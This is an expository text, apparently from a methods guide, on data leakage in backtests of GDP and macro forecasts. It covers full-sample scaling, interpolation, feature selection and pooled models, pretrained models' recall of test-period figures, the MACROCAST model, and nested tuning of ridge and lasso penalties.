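Scaling turns a figure into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the mean of its series. If the mean and standard deviation come from all 100 quarters, they include data from after the forecast date, but this does not always change the forecasts. A least-squares regression with a constant gives exactly the same forecasts whichever mean and standard deviation the forecaster uses, because its coefficients adjust. Decision trees are also unaffected, because they use only the order of the values.

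Whether features are scaled with the full sample or only the training data matters for regularised regressions, nearest-neighbour methods and neural networks. Growth was about −28 percent in 2020Q2 and 35 percent in 2020Q3. If the other 98 quarters had a mean of 2.2 percent and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, these two would raise the standard deviation to 5.1. A growth rate of −8 percent in 2008 would then scale to −2.0 instead of −4.1. The coefficient would have to be twice as large to have the same effect on the forecast, so a penalty on squared coefficients would be about four times as large. This could make the forecasts for 2016 to 2019 better or worse, but nobody could have made them at the time because the scaling uses data from 2020.

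*Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of forecasts of Singapore's current GDP growth, prevents leakage from scaling. At each step it recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the training data and applies them to the later rows. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026) first shifts each economic indicator to its release date, then scales it over a rolling window of 156 weeks. In the reverse order, the mean could include figures that had not yet been released.

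Outlier limits calculated from the full sample can do more damage. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) examines corporate bond trading strategies for which researchers had used such limits to remove or cap extreme returns. These filters removed the worst returns and raised reported Sharpe ratios (average excess return divided by volatility) from 0.5 to above 5. The forecaster in the running example would do something similar by discarding 2020Q2 as an outlier among all 100 quarters. Limits calculated from the training window are legitimate for training rows, but every test quarter should count in the score.

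Factors are another common source of leakage. A principal component is a weighted average of many indicators, with weights that capture as much of their common movement as possible. If every indicator moves ten times as much as usual in a quarter, that quarter counts 100 times as much in the weights. In a sample of 100 quarters, two such quarters in 2020 would outweigh the other 98 by about two to one. A factor estimated on all dates would then combine the indicators of 2016 mostly according to how they moved in the pandemic. Re-estimating the weights at each origin and recomputing the factor for all training rows with the new weights prevents this.

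Weights can leak even when they come from a sound economic theory. The consumption–wealth ratio cay, which is the gap between consumption and the level that households' assets and labour income imply, seemed to predict stock returns well. Brennan and Xia (2005), in *tay's as good as cay*, showed that its predictive power came mainly from estimating the relation between these variables on the whole sample. Whole-sample estimates are reasonable for testing whether a long-run relation exists, but they cannot show that an investor could have profited from it.

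*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), which describes software for detecting leakage in biomedical models, cites evidence that preprocessing can bias a test even without using the target, if its parameters are estimated using data outside the training set.

### Interpolation and gaps

Some forecasters interpolate quarterly figures to months so that they can combine GDP with monthly indicators. Suppose a quarterly figure is 2 for the fourth quarter and 5 for the first, and the forecaster assigns them to December and March. Linear interpolation gives 3 for January and 4 for February. The January value contains a third of the rise to the first-quarter figure, which does not come out until April, so using it in a forecast made on 15 February leaks future information. A model with both the December and January values can recover the first-quarter figure exactly, as 2 + 3 × (3 − 2) = 5. A safe alternative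 is to repeat the last published figure until the next one comes out.

Filling gaps backwards, which copies the next available value into an earlier gap, is worse. At origin 72 in the running example, BEA had not yet published growth for 2018Q4. Suppose a column holds, for each quarter, the growth rate known on the corresponding origin date. Its entry for 2018Q4 is blank, and back-filling inserts the entry for 2019Q1, which is the target of the forecast. Copying the previous value forward would not leak, though it would mix up the lags. Where a series starts late, there is no earlier value to copy. Hossain and Gani fill those dates with fixed constants chosen from physical knowledge. For an economic indicator, it is simpler to start the training rows later or drop the series.

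### Lags, rolling means and date labels

Off-by-one errors often let in future values, as a centred average does. In pandas, a rolling mean includes the current row's value. If the rows are labelled by target quarter, a three-quarter mean therefore contains the target, and the forecaster must first shift the series by the horizon. For a forecast of quarter 64 at h = 4, the newest usable quarter is 60. Shifting by one quarter instead of four would average quarters 61 to 63, which all come after the origin.

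Date labels cause similar errors. FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, labels each quarter by its first day, so growth in 2016Q1 is dated 1 January 2016. A filter that keeps everything dated up to 15 February 2016 includes that figure, although it came out in late April. Averages over an unfinished period also let in future data. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses statistics for the whole current day. It cannot run until midnight, so people who work from nine to five get a same-day forecast. Using the average interest rate for all of 2016Q1 in a forecast made in mid-February is the same error with quarterly data.

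### Choosing features with the whole sample in view

Suppose a forecaster has 100 candidate indicators, all independent noise, and calculates their correlations with growth over all 98 rows. The strongest correlation will typically be about 0.28, and the best five indicators together will seem to explain about 27 percent of the variance. Those five will probably beat the historical average even in an otherwise clean rolling-origin evaluation, because the forecaster used the test quarters to select them. Using all the rows to choose between growth rates and logarithms, or to choose a lag length, has the same effect on a smaller scale.

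Repeating the search at each origin, using only the training rows, fixes this. The selected indicators may then change from one origin to the next, which is evidence that the data are not enough to distinguish between them. A fixed list should come from research on earlier data, though even then the forecaster may know which indicators did well later.

### Pooled models

A pooled model estimates one set of coefficients from many series, for example GDP growth in 30 countries. This adds training data, but one country's data can reveal another's future. Suppose the forecaster trains on the first 60 quarters of every series. For the United States these end in 2015Q4, but for a country whose data start in 2006Q1 they end in 2020Q4. The model would then have trained on pandemic data before forecasting American growth in 2020. Hewamalage and colleagues note that the series in the M3 and M4 forecasting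 competitions do not line up in time, so this leakage can easily happen there.

Using the same calendar date as the origin for every series prevents this, provided that each country's figures are used only after their release. Holding out whole countries does not, because Canada's figures for 2020 would reveal the American slump. Predictors from the same period as the target are another source of leakage in such data, according to *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024). For instance, Canadian growth in 2016Q1 is not available for forecasting American growth in the same quarter.

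### Windows built before or after the split

Neural networks for forecasting usually train on windows, each pairing a run of past values with a later target. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) tested whether it matters if these windows are built before or after the data is split. They trained an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, on 1,462 daily temperature records from 2013 to 2017. For their "leaky" version, they built the windows first and then split them. For the clean version, they split the days first and built windows within each part. The table shows the percentage by which the leaky RMSE was below the clean one.

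| Window and horizon | 80/20 split by date | 70/10/20 split by date | 10-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days, 1 day ahead | 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 7 days, 1 day ahead | 2.3 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 3 days, 1 day ahead | 0.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 days, 2 days ahead | −2.5 | 1.6 | 19.3 |
| 10 days, 3 days ahead | 2.6 | 5.0 | 20.5 |

Albelali and Ahmed conclude that 10-fold cross-validation is the most vulnerable to this leak, but their design does not isolate the leak's effect. The ten folds were consecutive blocks, so for nine of them the network trained on days after the test block. This is also true of the clean version, so neither version measures how well the network would have forecast at the time.

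The effect is also too large for the supposed cause to explain. At three days ahead, a fold has about 145 test windows, and only the last 12 of their targets appear as inputs in later training windows. If the network forecast those 12 perfectly and the rest no better than before, the RMSE would fall by only about 4 percent, assuming errors of similar size. Unstable training may explain some of the remaining improvement. At two days ahead, the clean RMSE had a standard deviation of 0.47 across runs, compared with 0.012 for the leaky one. The leaky network was also more accurate two days ahead (RMSE 1.68) than one day ahead (1.86), which is implausible for temperature.

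When the data are split by date, almost nothing can leak. Each training target comes before every test target, and a test window that reaches back into the training days uses only data a real forecaster would have had. The remaining differences of −2.5 to 5.0 percent probably come from random variation in training and from slightly different test days, since building windows within each part removes 12 rows from every part when forecasting three days ahead.

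The advice to split first can't apply literally to the running example, because each test part is a single quarter and can't supply two lags. The forecast row has to take its lags from the training quarters.

### Rebuilding the features at every origin

All these repairs fit into one routine, in which the forecaster does the following at each origin.

1. Load the vintage of that date.
2. Compute the growth rates, trailing averages and trend gaps in each row from data up to the row's own date.
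3. Use the training rows alone to estimate means, standard deviations, outlier limits and factor weights, and to choose the features.
4. Apply these to the forecast row, fit the model and make the forecast.
5. Discard all of them before moving to the next origin.

Steps 2 and 3 have different cut-offs. A mean or a factor weight is a parameter, like a regression coefficient, so it may use the whole training window. A trend gap is a value for one row, so it may not use data from later quarters, even those inside the training window. With 60 to 99 quarters per origin, the one-sided HP filter has to run about 3,200 times in total, which takes very little computing time.

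### Audits and what they miss

The most useful check is a truncation audit. The forecaster deletes all data after date t, recomputes the features for rows up to t, and compares them with the values used in the evaluation. Any difference beyond rounding error means that later data affected the features. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026) audits 14 features this way, cutting the data at the last training date and again at the last validation date. The largest difference was about 0.00000002, which is rounding error. The same audit detects a leak in an earlier version of the study, which counted each card's transactions over the full data set.

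The audit should cover every origin, because a leak can go undetected at some of them. In the invented series, the centred average for quarter 5 is 3.00 on the full data. When the data are cut at quarter 5, software that averages the two quarters left in the window also gives 3.00, so the audit misses the leak. At quarter 4, the average is 2.33 on the full data and 1.50 on the cut data, which reveals the leak.

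Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, tested a close relative of this audit. Like the earlier check with the value 999, it alters later data and looks for a change in the output. It missed 18 of the 33 leaky data pipelines Fonseca built. Another common test, which compares results across shifted windows of data, missed all 33. Fonseca designed the pipelines to be hard to catch, so these rates don't measure how often the tests miss real leaks.

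Some leaks occurred at dates that the test did not sample. Others involved a threshold that the replacement value did not cross. For example, a feature that equals 1 if the next quarter's growth is negative stays at 0 when someone replaces a positive growth rate with 999, so the forecaster should also try −999. Still others came from relabelled values. A revised figure for 2015Q4 stored under December 2015 survives truncation because it carries an old date.

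Fonseca also wrote a program that checks the code itself, using the date each input becomes available. It caught all 33 leaks but also rejected 15 of 20 clean pipelines. Fonseca proved that no program can certify every possible pipeline as free of leaks if the availability of one figure may depend on the value of another. In ordinary forecasting, where a calendar determines availability, a program can do this.

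A check of release dates catches many relabelled values. The forecaster stores with each feature the latest release date of any figure used to build it, and the code stops if that date is after the origin. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) describes a similar system for predicting how students will progress. It marks each feature as admissible or not at the prediction date and forbids totals over a student's whole enrolment. The release-date check misses anything without a recorded date, which often includes means, factor weights and the decision to use a feature. It can also fail if the stored dates are wrong.

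A sudden large gain in accuracy should raise suspicion. In the tests by Koenig and colleagues, the best real-time model beat the average of professional forecasters by about 5 percent, so a single new feature that cuts the RMSE by 30 percent probably contains part of the answer. Lagging the feature by one more quarter is a simple check. The gain usually shrinks gradually if the signal is genuine and tends to disappear at once if it came from a leak. For example, lagging a centred three-quarter average by one quarter turns it into a trailing average, which no longer includes the following quarter. This check misses small leaks and leaks that make forecasts worse, and it can make a genuine signal look like a leak.

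The forecaster can also replace GDP growth with random numbers and rerun the whole procedure, including the feature search. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) lists better-than-chance accuracy on random labels as a symptom of leakage. A model that beats the historical average on many such random series must have had access to the answers. This test catches feature selection on the whole sample and features that contain the target. It misses leaks that pass through the indicators, such as factor weights estimated on all dates, because real indicators have no relation to a random target. Korkmaz found this in simulations without any real signal. A related test on shuffled outcomes flagged at least 92 percent of the data sets in which a feature contained the outcome, but when the leak was a future value of another variable, it flagged hardly more than it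 did in clean data.

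## Can a pretrained model be tested on quarters it may already have seen?

The repairs so far assume that a model learns only from the training rows the forecaster builds at each origin. A pretrained model has already learned from a large collection of other data when the forecaster downloads its weights, the numbers that store what it learned. A time series foundation model learns from many thousands of numerical series and can forecast a new one without further training. A language model learns from text, which includes news reports about most GDP releases.

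Suppose a forecaster runs the example with a language model whose training text ends in December 2024. By then, BEA had published a first figure for 35 of the 40 test quarters. To forecast growth in 2020Q2, the forecaster gives the model only the data available on 15 May 2020. The features don't leak later data, but the model was trained on years of commentary about that quarter's collapse. A truncation audit can't detect this leak, because deleting later rows from the table doesn't change the model's weights. Refitting at every origin doesn't help either if each refit starts from the same weights.

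Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call a model's prior exposure to the test quarters parametric leakage, to distinguish it from feature leakage, which enters through the inputs. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, prove that the model's outputs can't show how well it would have forecast without the later data. An accurate forecast may come from skill or recall, and an inaccurate one may be a real error or an imitation of what forecasters believed at the time.

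### Realised values and revised values

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, distinguish two kinds of exposure. Temporal contamination occurs when the training data include the outcomes the model later has to forecast. Revision bias occurs when the training data include revised figures, whereas a forecaster at the time had only early ones.

Removing later quarters from the training data can still leave revised figures for earlier ones. To build a leakage-free model for 15 February 2016, a developer might download GDP today and delete everything after 2015Q4. The model could not have seen growth in 2016Q1, but it would still have trained on figures revised after that February. Only the data vintage available on 15 February 2016 avoids both problems.

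Language models can mix first and revised figures. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for past GDP growth without giving it any data. They approximated its answers for 1980 to 2019 by a weighted average of the first and fully revised figures. The revised figures had a weight of 0.34 when they asked for first figures, and the first figures had a weight of 0.41 when they asked for revised ones.

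### What language models recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose training data runs to October 2023, for the first estimate of GDP growth in each quarter from 1990. Its mean absolute error was 0.15 percentage points for quarters before the cutoff and 0.95 for quarters after it. For the unemployment rate, the errors were 0.03 and 0.26 points.

Crane and colleagues found less precise recall of GDP. Claude's answers followed the business cycle but missed many quarterly swings. For the 2010s, their RMSE was 0.55 points against the first published figures and 1.07 against the revised ones. The two studies used different models and prompts, so neither result carries over to another model. In both, recall was much better for unemployment than for GDP, probably because unemployment moves more smoothly.

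Telling the model to ignore what came later does not solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 when judging whether GDP growth would exceed 2.5 percent. It was right 97.6 percent of the time before 2010, 98.0 percent between 2010 and its training cutoff, and 40 percent after the cutoff. The last figure covers only about five quarters, but the near-perfect score after 2010 is hard to explain without recall. Crane and colleagues likewise found that asking Claude for a forecast "as of" a past date made it only modestly less accurate than letting it use everything it had learned.

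Evidence from other forecasting questions supports this. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), Zehan Li and four co-authors tested nine models on 470 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They compared the models' results on questions they were told to treat as unresolved with their results on questions resolved after their cutoffs. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, cite a 52 percent gap between the two.

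Forecasts made in real time give the most direct evidence of the damage. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation before the outcomes were known. The forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale, although the same approach had matched existing benchmarks in simulated tests on past data.

### How much does exposure help a time series model?

Time series models may gain less than language models from having seen the test data, because a series may appear in their training data only once or twice, while thousands of articles repeat the same GDP figure. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured the gain with daily rainfall records in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* They checked value by value that 299 stretches of 576 days were in the training files of Chronos, a family of models from Amazon. They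 compared these with 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not in the files.

If exposure helped, Chronos should have forecast the first group better. It did slightly worse, apparently because those gauges were harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues found the data consistent with an advantage of at most about 5 to 6 percent of the model's loss, the error measure it minimises in training. The test could reliably detect only advantages of 11.5 percent or more.

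They then continued training six models on data to which they had added copies of certain stretches, each a known number of times. Most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures before they forecast the copied stretches noticeably better, and one never did. They estimated that Chronos had been exposed to each day of the rainfall records about once during its original training.

These results are more reassuring for rainfall than for GDP. US GDP appears in many public archives, often beside closely related series such as industrial production, so it has probably appeared in a model's training data more often than any single rain gauge's record. Two models from the TimesFM family also improved after training on near-copies and blends of a series, but not on the series itself.

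*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect. In the benchmark it examined, some models had been trained on three of the test data sets. It reports that those models had a mean squared error 47 to 184 percent lower than the best of the others. An error cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so the figures probably show how much higher the other models' errors were. Some of the gap may also come from differences in skill between the models.

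### MACROCAST

Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST to avoid both kinds of exposure. It has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, the latest Chronos model they tested.

1. Generate about ten million artificial series from seven kinds of random process. Some have trends and seasons, some return to a mean, and others contain sudden steps or spikes.
2. Cut each series at a random point and train the model to forecast the later part from the earlier part. This takes about 28 hours on one graphics processor, and the resulting weights are then frozen.
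3. For each month of the test, load FRED-MD, a database of monthly US indicators, as it stood in that month, and make the series stationary.
4. Estimate several econometric models on that vintage and use them to simulate 1,200 panels, each with 400 months of data. Build another 900 panels by joining randomly chosen blocks of the vintage's own data.
5. Starting from the frozen weights, train the model further on random slices of these panels. This fine-tuning takes nine minutes.
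6. Make the forecasts, then return to the frozen weights and repeat steps 3 to 5 with the next vintage.

MACROCAST learns how economic series behave from the econometric models in step 4. One represents the indicators as driven by up to three common factors, others let each indicator depend on past values of many indicators, and the simplest uses only an indicator's own past values. The vintage, rather than the simulation, prevents leakage here, because the 900 block panels contain real figures but only ones that forecasters already had.

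The test covers 123 series and about 300 monthly origins from August 1999 to December 2024, with horizons from the current month to 12 months ahead. Carriero and colleagues scored the forecasts against the vintage published about six months after the target month, and left out targets from January to June 2020. The benchmark was an autoregression with one lag, AR(1). The table shows the median ratio of each model's RMSE to the AR(1)'s, so a value below 1 means a smaller error than the benchmark's.

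| Model | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST beat the AR(1) for about 80 percent of series-horizon pairs, and it matched or beat Chronos-2 at every horizon in the table except the current month. Most gains were small, with a median improvement of 3 percent one month ahead and 0.5 percent a year ahead. Payroll employment was an exception, with an RMSE 25 percent below the AR(1)'s at one month. On a smaller set of 18 headline indicators, Chronos-2 was more accurate at 3 and 6 months.

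Chronos-2 received vintage data as inputs, but its training data may have included the test period. If so, its scores overstate how well it forecasts unseen quarters, which makes MACROCAST's near-tie more impressive. Chronos-2 did far better on housing, where its median ratio a year ahead was 0.762 against MACROCAST's 0.921. Carriero and colleagues suggest that this could partly reflect its broader training data. The test cannot show whether Chronos-2 learned from similar series or memorized the ones it was tested on.

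According to its abstract, MACROCAST rules out both forms of leakage "entirely", but a footnote gives an exception. The rules for making each series stationary and the list of series to exclude come from a 2016 article that chose them using the full revised sample, a common source of leakage. This probably matters little, because every model in the comparison used the same rules, which were already public for roughly the last third of the test period. The artificial series also reflect a kind of hindsight, because researchers who had lived through 2008 and 2020 decided how often to include sudden breaks.

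FRED-MD is monthly, so the test provides no direct evidence about GDP. A quarterly version would have to estimate the models in step 4 on as few as 60 observations, compared with 200 to 500 for MACROCAST's early vintages.

### Adding revisions to an existing model

Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, keeps Chronos-2's weights and adds a small regression whose inputs include the history of revisions. The regression forecasts both the first release for each period and the value 180 days later.

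Ahmed has not yet run the method on real data or with Chronos-2. In simulations with a simple linear model in place of Chronos-2, the revision features raised the mean absolute error for the later value from 1.01 to 1.23, averaged over five runs. More usefully, Ahmed warns that data as of the forecast date "cannot erase information already encoded in pretrained weights". Ahmed therefore recommends recording the exact version of the weights, their training cutoff and any known overlap with the test series, and labelling a historical test as exploratory if the overlap is unknown.

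### Testing only after the cutoff

The simplest remedy is to score only quarters that came after the model's training data, but there are very few of these. If the training data end in December 2023, the first clean origin in the running example is quarter 92, on 15 February 2024. The formula T − R − h + 1 then gives 100 − 92 − 1 + 1 = 8 errors one quarter ahead and 5 errors four quarters ahead, too few to tell a good method from a lucky one. None of them comes from a recession. Newer models leave fewer test quarters, and a model with training data into 2026 leaves none.

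Both the forecast origin and the target quarter have to come after the model's training cutoff. If the training data covers most of 2023, a four-quarter forecast of 2024Q1 made from early 2023 is effectively a forecast one or two quarters ahead.

Developers' stated cutoffs are also approximate. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo-2, an open language model, for statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. The last one they found was from November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. Training text from after the stated cutoff would be more harmful, so it is sensible to leave a margin between the cutoff and the first test quarter. Web search also has to be off, because it can return text published after the cutoff.

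Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff is a poor test for recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a large memory effect can go undetected when there are few observations after the cutoff. One period may also be harder to forecast than the other. In the rainfall study, Chronos was more accurate on data from after its release than on older data from the same gauges, because rainfall patterns had changed.

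Live testing, in which models forecast figures before their release, avoids these problems. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) uses this design for US indicators. For quarterly GDP, live testing produces four one-quarter-ahead errors a year, so collecting the 40 errors in the example would take ten years.

### Models trained separately for each date

Another remedy is to train a series of language models, each on text published before a different date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) does this with ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), by the same team, releases versions that follow instructions, the earliest with a cutoff in 1999. With one version per year, all 40 test quarters in the running example are usable.

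Point-in-time models are weaker than the strongest current models. The ChronoGPT versions that Arunkumar and colleagues used have about 1.55 billion parameters. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes larger ones, with up to 4 billion parameters, whose language comprehension approaches that of LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. If the forecaster intends to use a much stronger model, testing one of these does not measure that model's accuracy.

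They are still useful for estimating how much exposure helps. He and colleagues found a modest effect in forecasts of next-day stock returns from news. In one comparison in *DatedGPT* (2026), models that had seen the outcome period earned 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), against 28.3 for models that had not. Effects of this size are easier to detect in stock returns than in GDP because stock returns supply far more observations.

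Arunkumar and colleagues tried to measure the effect for GDP. They used language models to score Federal Reserve documents and added the scores to a model that estimated current-quarter growth. Over 50 quarters, the RMSE with language models that could have seen the future ranged from 0.9 percent higher to 3.4 percent lower than with dated models. The test could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.8 to 13.1 percent, so it remains unclear whether exposure helped. The underlying GDP model also did no better than the historical average.

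### Masking dates

Masking removes names and dates from the input to keep the model from recognizing the period it is forecasting, but it often fails with text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o an earnings call from the furniture maker Ethan Allen with the names, numbers, places and dates removed, and the model still identified the company, quarter and year.

Numerical series can also reveal the date. The collapse and rebound of 2020, for example, have no parallel in American quarterly data. If the forecaster supplies the whole history up to each origin, 22 of the 40 histories in the running example include the collapse of 2020Q2. Shortening or rescaling the history makes the date harder to identify, but also removes information that a real forecaster would have had. Even if a model fails to name the date, a pattern from its training data may affect its forecast.

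### Testing for memorisation

A direct test gives the model only a date. Arunkumar and colleagues asked language models whether first-release GDP growth was above 2 percent in each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a random quarter with growth above 2 percent gets a higher score than a random quarter without it. Guessing would give 0.5. A ChronoGPT version with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64, and 0.60 on the later quarters alone, apparently because of general associations with dates and eras. When they switched to a new dated model each year, the score was 0.48.

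Seven ordinary open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six scored clearly higher than the yearly dated models. They seemed to recall which years had strong growth. The data contain too few years with both strong and weak quarters to show whether the models recalled individual quarters.

Other tests check whether a text or series was in the training data, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it. Arunkumar and colleagues found that such scores mostly reflected the era and type of document. Yang and colleagues found that four similar scores could not distinguish rainfall records Chronos had trained on from those it had not, though they did detect copies planted many times in training data.

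A third kind of test, used by Eliseev and Seleznev in *Fake Date Tests* (2026), compares language models' forecasts under real and fake dates. For the 11 mid-quarter dates from May 2015 to November 2017, three models' GDP forecasts differed significantly between the real and fake dates in 28 of 33 cases. The date itself therefore affects the forecast, though a model could also react to a date through general knowledge of the period. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests whether a model's apparent skill is related to how much it has memorised.

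A positive result in any of these tests is a good reason to reject a historical evaluation, but a negative one proves little, because a different prompt might reveal what the first one missed. In the running example, a forecaster could use dated or synthetically pretrained models for all 40 origins and report a stronger model's few post-cutoff errors separately. The forecaster can gradually add to those post-cutoff errors by saving each new forecast, with its date and the exact model version, before BEA publishes the figure.

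## How should regularisation be set with so few quarters?

A model that the forecaster fits from scratch cannot have been trained on the test quarters, but it has very few rows to learn from. At the first origin, the running example has 58 rows for five features, or 56 rows for 16 features in the version with four lags. The table shows how the forecast error of a least-squares regression grows as the number of features approaches the number of rows. It assumes unrelated, normally distributed features and gives each RMSE as a multiple of σ, the standard deviation of the part of growth that the features cannot explain.

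| Features | RMSE on the 56 training rows | RMSE on new quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 1.51 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 3.71 |

A forecaster who knew the true coefficients would have an RMSE of 1 in both columns. As the number of features grows, the regression fits more of the noise, so the training errors shrink while the forecasts get worse.

Extra predictors can also hurt machine-learning methods that have built-in safeguards against overfitting. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of decision trees to forecast UK inflation from the price changes of individual products. The forecasts became slightly worse when each category of goods was described by 29 statistics instead of 11.

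### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

Least squares chooses the coefficients β that minimise the sum of squared errors. Regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients, with strength λ. *lassopack* (Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer, 2019), a guide to software for these methods, gives the three usual versions. For standardised features and a target measured from its mean, these versions minimise the following.

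Ridge: Σ(yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + λ Σβⱼ²

Lasso: Σ(yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + λ Σ|βⱼ|

Elastic net: Σ(yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + λ [α Σ|βⱼ| + (1 − α) Σβⱼ²]

The first sum runs over the rows and the others over the features. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of the two penalties.

With a single feature, the ridge solution is

β = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ)

A standardised feature has a variance of 1, so over 60 quarters Σxᵢ² is 60. Least squares gives a coefficient of Σxᵢyᵢ / 60, and ridge multiplies it by 60 / (60 + λ). This shrinks the coefficient by a quarter when λ = 20 and by half when λ = 60.

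The lasso shrinks each coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, here λ/120, without passing it. Small coefficients become zero, while large ones change little. The table shows the effect of λ = 20 on a strong and a weak feature, each taken separately.

| Least squares | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.614 |
| 0.10 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.014 |

The methods also differ when features move together, as employment and industrial production do. According to Ahrens and colleagues, the lasso typically keeps one feature from such a group, ridge gives the group similar coefficients, and the elastic net keeps or drops them together. Ridge also shrinks a signal less when several features share it. If two features are identical, ridge splits the effect between them, and with λ = 20 their combined coefficient is 60/70 of the least-squares value, compared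 with 60/80 for a single feature.

None of the three penalises the constant, so the forecast approaches the historical average as λ grows. A regularised regression therefore lies between least squares and that benchmark.

Some programs sum the squared errors and others average them, which changes the scale of λ. With 60 quarters, the ridge λ of 20 for the sum becomes 20/60, or 0.33, for the average. The choice also matters in an expanding window. With the sum, a fixed λ of 20 multiplies a coefficient by 0.75 at 60 quarters and by 0.83 at 99, whereas a fixed λ with the average shrinks it equally at both.

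### Trading bias for variance

Shrinking a coefficient makes it wrong on average (bias) but less dependent on the noise in a particular sample (variance). Suppose 16 features, exactly uncorrelated in a sample of 60 quarters, contribute equally to growth and together explain 25% of its variance. The unexplained part has a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected RMSE of a ridge forecast is then √(4 + squared bias + variance).

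| λ | Share of each coefficient kept | Squared bias | Variance | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.07 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.16 |
| 48 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 2.16 |
| 300 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 2.23 |
| unlimited | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 2.31 |

The best λ is 48, the unexplained variance divided by the square of one coefficient. Weaker features and noisier targets need a stronger penalty. The gain is modest, about 5 percent over least squares and 7 percent over the historical average, but the features here are exactly uncorrelated, which is the easiest case for least squares. With the chance correlations assumed in the earlier table, the RMSE of least squares would be about 2.4, worse than the historical average.

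The RMSE also stays within 1 percent of its minimum for any λ between 20 and 100, so a forecaster needs λ to be only roughly right. Sixty quarters are too few to determine it more precisely.

### Choosing λ inside each origin

The formula for the best λ depends on the true coefficients, which are unknown, so in practice the forecaster tries several values and compares their forecasts. Chen and colleagues describe a common shortcut of running the whole evaluation once for each value and keeping the one with the lowest error over the full period. They point out that this introduces look-ahead bias, because the setting used for an early forecast then depends on errors from later quarters.

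If a model in the running example missed the slump and the rebound of 2020 by 30 points each and the other 38 quarters by 2 points each, those two quarters would account for 92 percent of the total squared error. The λ used to forecast 2016Q1 would then be chosen mainly for how well it predicted the pandemic quarters.

Nested rolling-origin tuning avoids this by running a small rolling-origin evaluation inside each training set. For a one-quarter horizon, the forecaster does the following.

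1. At the outer origin t, take the training data and 20 candidate values of λ.
2. For each value, forecast each of the last 12 quarters of the training data from the inner origin one quarter before it, using only rows whose targets were known by then.
3. Choose the λ with the smallest RMSE over the 12 inner errors.
4. Refit the model with that λ on the whole training set, forecast quarter t + 1 and store the error.
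5. Move the outer origin forward one quarter and start again.

At the first outer origin, the inner origins are quarters 48 to 59 and the inner forecasts cover 2013Q1 to 2015Q4. Scaling is done separately at each inner origin. With 40 outer origins, 12 inner origins and 20 regularisation values, tuning takes 9,600 fits, plus 40 final fits. At a horizon of four quarters, the inner origins must end at t − 4 so that every inner target is known at the outer origin t.

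Ridge fits take almost no time, but with slower models it helps to reuse inner forecasts, as Chen and colleagues do. The inner forecast made at quarter 59 is the same whether the outer origin is 60 or 71, so one pass over quarters 48 to 99 with each of the 20 λ values produces every forecast needed, in 52 × 20 = 1,040 fits. With vintages, this works if each inner forecast uses the vintage of its own date. The forecaster stores the forecasts and recomputes their errors at each outer origin, because the outcomes may have been revised.

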